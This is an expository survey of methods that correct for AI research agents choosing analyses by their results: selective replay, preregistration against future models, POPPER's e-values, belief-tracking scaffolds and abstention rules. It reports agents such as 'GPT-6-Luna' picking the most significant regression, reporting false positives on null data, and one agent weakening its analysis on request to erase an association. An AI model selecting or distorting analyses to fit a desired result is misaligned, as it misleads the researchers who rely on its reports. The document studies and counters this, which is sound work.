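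For a realistic case, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration surveys and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for its "most compelling finding". Luna tried the same regression on six welfare questions and reported the one about support for the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. Its log called the other regressions a "breadth check", but it also recorded that it had chosen this outcome for having the clearest negative estimate. In the reruns, Luna chose this analysis 79 times out of 500 when the subsample was favourable and 32 times out of 500 when it wasn't. The corrected p-value is

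0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.03

which is about 2.4 times the original. The finding remained significant even after allowing for the limited number of reruns. It also went against the think tank's interest, so the selection favoured a clear result over the answer the user would have liked.

The same analysis had an m-value of 0.23 when the researchers compared it with 811 analyses from agents with different personas, so it was typical of what agents try on these data. Luna's choice of it clearly depended on the result, but the researchers could not have learned this from the m-value alone.

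### What the corrected p-value guarantees

Suppose that the null hypothesis is true and the agent has chosen this analysis. As the dataset and the number of reruns grow, the probability that the corrected p-value is 0.05 or less settles at or below 5 per cent. The method needs no theory of how the agent searches, which is its main attraction, because any such theory could be out of date with the next model. It does need several other things:

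- The user must write the prompt without having seen the data and must not revise it in response to results.
- The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. Time series don't qualify.
- The chosen test must be valid when somebody fixes it in advance. Replay doesn't remove confounding or repair a wrong standard error.
- The agent must choose the analysis often enough for reruns to reproduce it.
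- The agent must describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two descriptions match.
- The result must influence the agent's choice at least as strongly in the subsamples as in the full data.

The last condition is the hardest to check. A weak effect elsewhere in the data might attract the agent's attention in the full dataset but be too small to detect in a subsample a tenth of the size. The correction could then be too small, and extra reruns would only estimate the wrong correction more precisely. The immigration example also fits the theory imperfectly because it has only 46 independent countries, and each subsample contains 16 of them.

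Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on their simulated trials and on data from three published economics experiments about workplace wellness, mothers' labour supply and ethical consumption. To ensure the published data contained no treatment effect, they shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received. They also added a real effect to some of the simulated trials. The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's main finding was significant before and after correction. A corrected finding counts as significant only if the upper limit of its margin of error is below 0.05.

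| Data | Agent's own p-value | Test fixed in advance | After selective replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, 99 simulated trials | 98.0% | 5% by design | 5.1% |
| No effect, 102 datasets from published experiments | 97.1% | 5% by design | 5.9% |
| Employment raised by 6.2 points, 99 trials | 100% | 78.8% | 49.5% |
| Employment raised by 9.6 points, 99 trials | 100% | 99.0% | 87.9% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives but also missed half of the smaller real effects. The false-positive rate was low partly because, in 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, no rerun chose the original analysis again, and the method counts a finding as not significant when that happens. This default is safe, but an open-ended request such as "find something interesting" may often trigger it.

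Reruns are also expensive. The immigration example took 1,000, which would come to about $1,700 for a single p-value at the $1.68 a run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different model and task. Adding reruns until the finding becomes significant is another form of selection, so it requires a sequential method, such as a test based on e-values.

### Agents that select in one setting and not in another

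Agents differ so much that no fixed correction would work for all of them. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage and asked each for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. GPT-6-Luna found that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with p = 0.025. Replay raised the p-value to 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so the finding no longer passed the stricter test.

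The reruns also show how the selection worked. Agents could measure employment in several ways and could choose whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. They chose a given option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result on their data as when it didn't. Reviewing models still judged 99.5 per cent of the analyses sound, because each choice was defensible on its own.

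On the same data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to select the strongest result. It wrote, "I did not lead with the most statistically compelling result", explaining that it had looked at about 30 results. When rerun, it chose the original analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable subsamples. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data made no significant difference. But the same model reported significant findings in 74 per cent of the simulated trials without effects. On the wellness data, Luna reported a significant effect in all 34 datasets, although none contained an effect. An agent's restraint on one task is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave on another.

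### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers often use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts before running a statistical test on the labels. They can change the wording of the prompt, the format of the answer or the temperature (which sets how random the output is) until the test gives the result they want. Anyone who repeats the final prompt on the same model may get the same labels, so the result will seem reproducible.

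Preregistration is the standard protection in other fields. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data, so they can't adapt the plan to data that don't yet exist. Preregistration fails with a released language model, because the researcher can query the model first, find a prompt that works, and then register that prompt as if it were the first one tried.

Thomas and colleagues use a future model so that the researcher cannot have seen the final results before registering the analysis. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released. The registration has to include the prompts and settings, the exact data, the statistical test, and how to handle unusable answers. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider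 to decide whether a new model qualifies. Otherwise, researchers could reject models until one produces the result they want.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The researchers assumed that humans wrote them all, because public language models were not yet widely available. In the other, models picked the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The later day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a hack when a model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53 per cent of pairs.

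In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74 per cent) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73 per cent) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also registered the procedure on 25 March 2026, as they advise. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it.

These rates are easier to interpret alongside the share of all combinations of model and configuration that crossed the threshold. In the diary task, that share was 24 per cent (44 of 184 usable combinations). Of the hacks found on one model, 27 per cent also crossed the threshold on the next, so the search gave almost no advantage on the new model. In the review task, 12 per cent of all combinations crossed the threshold but 26 per cent of hacks carried over, so some of the advantage remained.

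The threshold in the diary task was also very low. A model answering at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31 per cent of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this threshold to detect small shifts, and they note that statistical significance would require 59 per cent. Only two of the 44 hacks reached that level. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small shifts in a model's answers than about false discoveries that a researcher could have published.

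The method doesn't seem to miss real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did. The wait for the next model is also short, with a median of 10 days between eligible releases.

A researcher could still cheat by registering many configurations in private and publishing only the one that works. This would often succeed, because four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that crossed the threshold. For the same reason, waiting for a newer model without committing to a configuration offers little protection. Registries counter private multiple registration by flagging near-duplicates and making registrations public after a delay.

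A more basic limit is that changing the model removes only biases that depend on the model. If a researcher drops inconvenient food diaries before registering, the next model will receive the same biased sample. If an agent writes a regression script that measures immigration by flow instead of stock, the script gives the same estimate whichever model runs it. The method suits studies in which a language model produces the data, but it can't correct the choice among regressions in the immigration experiments.

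### The errors they control and the records they need

| | m-value | Selective replay | Preregistration for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Data | Agent and prompt | Data, prompts and test |
| Varied | Analysis | Data | Language model |
| Error controlled | Flagging a randomly picked analysis as extreme | Rejecting a true null hypothesis after choosing the analysis | Tuning prompts and settings to the model that gives the final result |
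| Main blind spot | Mistakes that most analyses share | Changes by the user along the way | Choices that don't depend on the model |
| Needed on record | Every specification with its result, the reviewer's verdicts, and the personas and prompts | The original prompt, files, tools and model version, the final code, and a statement of the analysis | A dated plan, the eligibility rule, and all outputs of the final model |

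The m-value has the widest use because it needs only the original analyst's result and the data, so it can be applied even to a human team's paper from years ago. Only selective replay corrects the p-value itself. It directly measures the agent's tendency to discard attempts, so it doesn't need a record of the discarded ones, but it does need the agent to remain available. Companies retire models, as Luo and colleagues found when they had to replace the one that wrote AI Scientist v2's code. A laboratory that wants a corrected p-value should therefore run the replay when it runs the analysis, because the agent may no longer be available by the time a reader questions the result.

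## Tests meant to refute and written records of belief

The m-value and selective replay are used to evaluate a result after an agent has found it. Earlier in the process, a scaffold can require the agent to run tests that might count against its claim, or to write down what it believes and which evidence changed its mind.

### How POPPER combines tests

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. A user supplies a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. POPPER then works in rounds:

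1. A design agent derives a measurable consequence and states a null hypothesis for it, for example that ZAP70's activity across tissues does not correlate with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway.
2. A relevance checker, which is another call to the language model, scores how strongly the test bears on the main hypothesis and sends weak proposals back.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
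4. A program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running total. POPPER stops when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate that the user will accept, or when it runs out of permitted tests.

An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. POPPER uses the conversion

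e = κ · p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

The values in the paper's examples fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of e is the integral of 0.5/√p over that range, which is 1.

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and the user accepts a 5 per cent error rate, so the threshold is 20.

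| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 20.8 |

The product passes 20 at the third test, so POPPER rejects the null and stops, although the third p-value would not be significant by itself.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who can place only fair bets. If he starts with £1, he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, whichever bets he chooses and whenever he stops. The agent can therefore choose each test based on earlier results and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold. This doesn't work with ordinary p-values, because an agent that keeps testing until one falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed.

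The freedom to stop testing makes real effects harder to detect. Fisher's method, an older way of combining a fixed number of independent tests, would give a p-value of about 0.002 for the same three results, whereas a product of 20.8 corresponds to a p-value of 0.048. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, so an agent that adds a test with such a weak result reduces the product.

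### Which hypothesis POPPER tries to refute

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the user's, and it counts a rejected null as support for the user's hypothesis. What the test can show therefore depends heavily on the choice of null. In the tank, if the hypothesis is "brightness depends on distance", a few readings within 50 centimetres will reject the null overwhelmingly but leave the inverse-square law untested. To test that law, the agent would have to propose that the water absorbs light, with the inverse-square law as the null, and then measure at 5 metres.

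If the product never reaches the threshold, the prompt for the final summary requires the model to conclude "False", even if it believes the statement. This rule stops the model from relying on its prior, but it treats a lack of evidence for the hypothesis as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The error rate holds under three conditions:

- **Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every sub-test must be true too.
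- **Fresh evidence.** Given all the data used so far, the next e-value must still average at most 1 under the null. The agent must choose a test before seeing the data for it, and its training must be independent of those data.
- **Stopping.** The decision to stop may depend only on data that the agent has already used.

POPPER shows its design agent only the names and descriptions of the data columns, which keeps the agent from picking a test by its result. But the databases are public, and the language model's training data may have included information about their contents. The agent may also use the same evidence twice. In one published run, about the gene GRAP2, the first test correlated the activity of GRAP2 and interleukin-2 across tissues. The next test to pass the relevance check used the same table to determine whether tissues without GRAP2 also lack interleukin-2. The two tests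 largely measure the same pattern. In the extreme case, running a single test twice with p = 0.01 would contribute a factor of 5 each time, and the product of 25 would pass the threshold of 20 with no new evidence.

An irrelevant sub-test breaks the implication condition. POPPER wrongly validated the hypothesis that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. It had proposed a sound test of whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2, but the execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The resulting p-value was highly significant, but it was not evidence about interleukin-2. Because POPPER multiplies the e-values from its sub-tests, one such result can outweigh all the others. A p-value of one in a million gives an e-value of 500. The relevance checker couldn't have caught the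 mistake because it reads only the proposal, not the analysis.

The checker still matters. Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86 published findings from the DiscoveryBench collection, and on 20 genes for each of two immune proteins. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The table shows the percentages of false and then true hypotheses that each version validated, with a permitted error rate of 10 per cent.

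| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10 / 64 | 8 / 58 | 9 / 59 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13 / 61 | 34 / 90 | 30 / 72 |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31 / 74 | 26 / 80 | 17 / 65 |

The guarantee also depends on the model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, nearly eight times the permitted rate. The arithmetic was the same, so the p-values or the choice of tests must have been bad.

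These figures leave out an important kind of error, false positives from confounding. Two genes that are both active mainly in immune cells will correlate across tissues even if neither regulates the other. In the GRAP2 run, the design agent proposed a test on the mistaken premise that there would be no meaningful correlation without regulation, and the checker scored the test 0.8 out of 1. Shuffling a column destroys confounded associations along with genuine ones, so the measured rates cover only false positives from chance and from some irrelevant tests.

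Most validated hypotheses can be false even when the false-positive rate is low, as Huang and colleagues stress. Suppose a system generates 100 hypotheses about interleukin-2, of which 10 are true. At its measured rates, POPPER would validate about 6 of the true ones and 7 of the false ones. A further procedure can use e-values to limit the share of false discoveries, but Huang and colleagues have not tried it.

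They also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who worked on 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks. POPPER had similar error rates and took about a tenth of the time. But there were only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so the comparison could have revealed only a large difference in accuracy.

### The case for adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that reanalysing existing databases, as POPPER does, is not enough. When a coding agent writes a faulty program, it fails its tests, and each round of testing rules out more wrong programs. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset gets no such correction. It can change the sample, the model and the controls, and each change may add another explanation that fits the data. They conclude that only a new measurement, such as the reading at 5 metres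 in the tank, can decide between these explanations.

Fa and Culjak therefore want readers to treat an agent's findings in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. For observational studies, they propose a "falsification-first" standard. Every claim would come with the best attempt to refute it, including targeted checks for confounding, selection, measurement error and arbitrary analytic choices. Journals would require a runnable analysis package and encourage reviewers to have an agent use it to try to refute the main claim.

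The usual objection to such demands is that a serious attempt at refutation takes too much effort. Before agents, it took time that researchers under pressure to publish preferred to spend on writing. Fa and Culjak reply that an agent that can easily produce analyses can produce refutations just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out. This argument is persuasive for reanalysis but less so for the experiments in their title, because even if an agent designs the experiment, someone must still pay for the laboratory, the materials and the patients. Someone must also judge whether each refutation is sound, which takes more work as the number of refutations grows.

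Fa and Culjak's demonstration shows why it is difficult to judge refutations. Two agents analysed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no association. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points on a 0-to-27 scale for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (95 per cent interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855). Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions.

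The estimates conflict less than the conclusions do. In the first agent's units, the second agent's interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. The instructions also prescribed much of the difference. They required the first agent to use the survey's sampling weights and a long list of controls, and the second to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex.

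The second agent also illustrates a problem with the proposed standard. When asked to make an association disappear, it did so with a weaker analysis. A reviewer's agent told to refute a claim could do the same to a true finding, as Balani and Panda's model did when they asked it for harsh criticism. A workable standard would therefore have to define a successful refutation in advance, for example as an analysis at least as precise as the original whose interval excludes the original estimate.

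Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary, because agents with access to automated laboratories will be able to run the deciding experiments themselves. But the A-Lab was an automated laboratory, and its software still misidentified known compounds as new ones. This suggests that access to a laboratory won't be enough if the system checks only for the expected answer when interpreting the results.

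### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, make an agent record how probable it considers each hypothesis, using a set of rules and tools called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, or HEP. The agent registers each hypothesis together with an observation it predicts, a probability and a written reason for that probability. From then on, a program enforces several rules:

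- The probability can change only when the agent attaches a piece of evidence, and the agent must explain the change. For calculations and analyses, the agent must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise, the log keeps the evidence but the probability stays put.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve one that it can't test further if it gives a reason.
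- The agent can refine a hypothesis, or merge it with others, only after attaching evidence to it or reaching a verdict on it.
- Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave the protocol to an agent running GPT-5.5 and asked it to find out which crystal structures a fixed machine-learning model of atomic forces favors in three families of compounds, and why. In one family, the agent considered a textbook explanation based on how certain ions distort their surroundings. It gave this explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered that to 0.14 after testing it. It then tried a refined version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and turned to a different explanation.

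Records like these let a reader check the agent's reasoning with Bayes' rule. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.14 means that the agent treated the evidence as about six times as likely if the explanation was false as if it was true. The reader can look up the calculation and judge whether it justifies so large a change.

However, the language model, not the program, assigns these probabilities, and the same model certifies the evidence that is supposed to justify changing them. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge this and suggest automatic checks or an independent auditor as a next step. Their finding that every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up as supported shows the need for such a check. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely, and they leave both readings open.

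Merged hypotheses had an average starting probability of 0.81, so a typical one already met the threshold for support before it had any evidence of its own. Some of that confidence comes legitimately from the hypotheses that were merged. But if merging means asserting several claims together, the combination can't be more probable than its least probable part. The agent gave a probability of 0.97 to one final rule that ranks four separate chemical effects. If the four parts were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability above 0.99.

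Takahara and Mizoguchi's comparison with an ordinary planning agent shows that the HEP agent follows the protocol, but not that it reasons better. They ran each agent three times, with the same model and computational tools. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With HEP, a belief update followed evidence in 78 per cent of cases. But only the HEP agent had a tool for updating beliefs, and each use of it that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare how often the two agents reached correct answers, and they did not remove the rules one at a time to see which mattered.

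Weaker models benefited less from the protocol. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and either reached a verdict on each one or shelved it. GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left about a third unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached any results.

### EpiCompass

Yu and colleagues tie the record of beliefs more closely to the data. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, works on tasks where each hypothesis is a formula that a program can run. After every experiment, it runs all the hypotheses on all the data so far and labels each experiment as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis. It arranges the hypotheses in a tree, where each link records which conflicts a new hypothesis resolves and which earlier successes it loses. An agent therefore can't forget a conflicting result or misremember what its formula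 predicted.

The tree guides the agent in three ways. First, the language model reads the table of prediction errors and divides a total credence of 1 among the hypotheses, with instructions to prefer simpler ones when the fit is similar. Second, each time the agent proposes a hypothesis, the model generates four candidates and picks the one that best combines agreement with the data and a new direction. To help, the scaffold lists open directions: experiments that no hypothesis explains, inputs that the agent has never varied or has tried at only two values, and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment separates. Third, when the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree, and the agent may confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

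The model again assigns the credences itself, and because they must add up to 1, they only compare the hypotheses on the list. If the inverse-square law is the only hypothesis for the tank, it gets a credence of 1 however badly it fits. The open directions would help only partly. If the agent had also proposed absorption, the scaffold would flag that its close readings don't separate the two laws. But if the agent hadn't proposed absorption, five readings between 10 and 50 centimetres would make the input look well explored.

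Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with plain ReAct, with Hypothesis Search, which generates four candidates and picks one, and with a version of POPPER that tests the current hypothesis before submission and tells the agent whether it passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on NewtonBench's altered physical laws, then on ActiveSciBench-Chem's enzyme reactions.

| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3.7-Flash | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
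|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.6 / 64.2 | 37.7 / 87.7 | 66.5 / 69.1 |
| Hypothesis Search | 49.9 / 61.7 | 40.3 / 80.2 | 67.0 / 70.4 |
| POPPER version | 53.7 / 75.3 | 44.2 / 70.4 | 66.5 / 67.9 |
| EpiCompass | 60.9 / 79.0 | 53.0 / 90.1 | 72.1 / 85.2 |

EpiCompass did best in all six comparisons, but some margins were small. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, it led ReAct by two of the 81 tasks in ActiveSciBench-Chem. The POPPER version helped in three comparisons, made no difference in one and did harm in two, including a 17-point drop with Gemini-3.7-Flash. One possible reason is that temperature and acidity shift the measured reaction rates by about 5 per cent, which the required law leaves out. Even a correct law's predictions are therefore slightly off, and a strict test would reject it. EpiCompass allows a 6 per cent error.

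On DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass cut the typical prediction error to between a sixth and a seventeenth of the best competitor's, depending on the model, but the explanations hardly improved. With two of the three models, only one run in 33 met the benchmark's standard for both prediction and explanation.

The ablations, in which Yu and colleagues removed one part after another, help to explain where the gains come from. They used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

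| | NewtonBench | ActiveSciBench-Chem | Error on DiscoverPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| No belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also no check before submission | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
| Also no choice among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

Updating the credences accounts for most of the gain in chemistry, less than a quarter of the gain on NewtonBench, and none of the improvement in prediction on DiscoverPhysics. On both physics benchmarks, choosing among several candidates mattered most. Each row of the table removes one more part than the row before, so the table can't show what belief updates would achieve alone.

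EpiCompass also led agents to collect more data. On DiscoverPhysics, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 7.7 rounds before submitting, compared with 5.5 under ReAct, and spent most of the extra rounds on experiments. Both agents had the same limit, so this is a legitimate benefit of the scaffold. But a plain instruction to keep experimenting might have achieved part of it without a record of beliefs.

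The agent's errors are the clearest sign that the record affects belief revision. In 243 NewtonBench runs with each scaffold, the agent recognised a conflict but kept its hypothesis in 15.7 per cent of runs under ReAct and 9.5 per cent under EpiCompass (about 38 and 23 runs). Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1 to 19.8 per cent. Failures to explore enough hypotheses fell by only two percentage points, to 14.8 per cent.

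### Can a scaffold repair the reasoning?

Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that agents often ignored evidence, conclude that scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning and that developers will have to train models to reason better. In their statistical model of which runs succeed, the language model's reasoning ability, measured separately with test questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance. The task and its scope accounted for 30.1 per cent and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

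The 1.5 per cent figure covers only two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. They differ mainly in how the agent calls its tools, which is in free text with ReAct and in a fixed format with structured tool calling. Neither requires the agent to record a belief, respond to conflicting evidence or check its answer. Switching between them unsurprisingly changes little, and the result doesn't show what effect a different kind of scaffold would have.

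A factor's share of the variance depends on what researchers choose to vary. Across Yu and colleagues' twelve NewtonBench averages in the table above, the choice of language model accounts for 82 per cent of the variance and the scaffold for 16 per cent. If only ReAct and Hypothesis Search are included, the scaffold's share drops below 1 per cent. On ActiveSciBench-Chem, with all four scaffolds, the scaffold accounts for 41 per cent and the language model for 33 per cent. These percentages aren't comparable with Ríos-García and colleagues' because this calculation is much simpler than their model. A scaffold can also bring a large gain even when scaffolds account for a small share of the variance. With the two Gemini models, EpiCompass solved 14 to 15 percentage points more of the NewtonBench tasks than ReAct did.

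For their second argument, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which they regard as an extreme form of scaffolding. One or two steps were enough to improve results when agents trained a program to predict material properties. When agents had to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution, they improved only if they received nearly the whole successful run. This is good evidence that a better start doesn't repair the later reasoning. But EpiCompass shows an agent the conflicts in its own data, which a record of another run's early steps doesn't do. Ríos-García and colleagues analyzed reasoning patterns only in ReAct traces, so their analysis can't show that the patterns persist under other scaffolds.

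The newer results do, however, support much of what Ríos-García and colleagues say about the language model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison on NewtonBench, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored lower with every scaffold than Muse-Glimmer-30B did with plain ReAct. Even with EpiCompass, no model solved more than 18 per cent of the hard laws in complex systems. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that their own scaffold, HEP, does not substitute for a capable model, and they cite Ríos-García and colleagues in support.

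Both sides can therefore be right about different claims. A scaffold can raise a model's success rate considerably by making it use an ability more often, for instance by showing it a conflict it would have overlooked. It can't supply an ability the model lacks, because the same model interprets the conflict, proposes the alternatives and assigns the credences. "Scaffolds alone cannot repair the reasoning" is true if repair means removing the failures, since EpiCompass left well over half of the unrevised beliefs in place, but it would be wrong to claim that scaffolds make no difference. The direct test would be to run EpiCompass or HEP in Ríos-García and colleagues' eight domains and label the traces in the same way.

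Training and scaffolds may also be less separate than the dispute suggests. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on number games from other runs that had used a helpful prompt, and the models kept some of the benefit without the prompt. Developers could do the same with records from HEP or EpiCompass, but they would first have to check the credences against the outcomes. Otherwise, the model would learn to imitate its predecessor's confidence even where the evidence had not justified it.

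## Reporting that the evidence is insufficient

When POPPER's tests fail to reach their threshold, its final summary labels the hypothesis "False", even if the tests were too weak. A system could avoid this error by abstaining, which means declining to answer or stating that the evidence is insufficient.

### Four kinds of result

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its lamp looks dimmer at 5 metres than the inverse-square law predicts. The table gives invented estimates from four tanks, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. Each detector reading has a 5 per cent error. The laboratory knows the lamp's strength in the first three tanks, but in the fourth it has to infer both the strength and any extra dimming from two readings.

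| Kind of result | Measurement | Brightness at 5 metres compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the claim | One reading at 5 metres | 39% below (45% to 33% below) |
| Evidence against the claim | Three readings at 5 metres, in a tank with reflective walls | 12% above (6% to 18% above) |
| Null result from a test able to detect the effect | Eleven readings at 5 metres, in clearer water | 1% below (4% below to 2% above) |
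| Data that cannot decide | One reading at 10 centimetres and one at 50, extrapolated | 39% below (89% below to 243% above) |

The intervals in the last two rows both include zero, so an agent could describe either result as "no significant effect". But the eleven readings rule out a shortfall of 10 per cent, whereas the two close readings rule out almost nothing. The estimate of 39 per cent from the two close readings happens to be exactly right, but the laboratory cannot know that.

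Whether a test is sensitive enough depends on the smallest effect that matters. At the 5 per cent significance level, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error. With independent errors, the mean of two readings at 5 metres has a standard error of 5/√2, or 3.5 per cent, so the test can detect a shortfall of about 10 per cent. An agent that reports a null result should therefore state the smallest effect its test could have detected. The language model that called a null result from 24 cases "credible" did not state this.

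More readings would eventually settle the question in the fourth tank, but in other cases more data of the same kind would never help. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates data-analysis problems that include such cases. In one scene, the question is how much irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers irrigate more often where the soil is permeable, but permeable soil also erodes less, and nobody has measured permeability. Comparing irrigated and dry fields would therefore underestimate the effect, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low.

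The scene also includes a subsidy that influences whether farmers irrigate but has no direct effect on erosion. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. It provides some information, but determining the average effect over all fields requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was to claim, usually because of an instrument, that the data could determine an effect when they could not.

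### The threshold for answering

Whether to abstain depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and abstention scores 0. If the agent's best answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth more than abstaining when

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 4 > 0

which simplifies to 5p > 4, or p > 0.8. In general, if a correct answer gains g and a wrong one costs c, the agent should answer when p > c/(g + c).

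In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the reading at 5 metres gave absorption a probability of 91 per cent. Reporting absorption would score 0.91 − 4 × 0.09, or 0.55 points, on average, so the agent should answer. When the detector might have been faulty, the probability was only about 50 per cent. Answering would then lose 1.5 points on average, so the agent should abstain until it has checked the detector.

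Abstaining can also do harm, for example by delaying a decision. If it carries a 1-point penalty, the threshold falls to 0.6. The threshold can also differ between endorsing and rejecting a claim. Suppose abstaining has no penalty, but the agent loses 9 points for endorsing a false claim and 4 for rejecting a true one. It should then endorse a claim only if the probability that it is true is above 0.9, and reject it only if the probability that it is false is above 0.8. These thresholds assume that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

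### Coverage and selective risk

When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of them wrong has a coverage of 60 per cent and a selective risk of 10 per cent. Under the scoring rule above, it earns 54 − 24 = 30 points. If it had also answered the other 40 questions and got half of them right, its selective risk would have risen to 26 per cent and its score would have fallen to −30.

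The 80 per cent threshold applies to each question separately, so a system with a risk of 10 per cent can meet it on average and still answer questions on which it should abstain. Suppose all 6 errors were among 20 difficult questions. Those 20 answers earned 14 − 24 = −10 points, so the system would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

Lowering coverage reduces risk only if the system withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. Researchers test this by gradually raising the confidence required for an answer and plotting the risk at each level of coverage.

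### Checking a claim condition by condition

In February 2026, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, proposed a method that decides whether to support a scientific claim, refute it or abstain. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold, usually two to four, and marks the critical ones. "Drug A lowers blood pressure in older adults" might become "the participants were older adults" and "blood pressure fell more with drug A than without it".
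2. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares every condition with every sentence of the evidence. It keeps the highest score for support and the highest for contradiction. The condition then counts as contradicted, supported or missing, and contradiction takes priority.
3. If any critical condition is contradicted, the verdict is "refutes". If all are supported, it is "supports". Otherwise it is "not enough information".
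4. For each critical condition, a program takes the difference between the two scores, ignoring its sign. The largest difference is the system's confidence, and the system abstains if this falls below a threshold.

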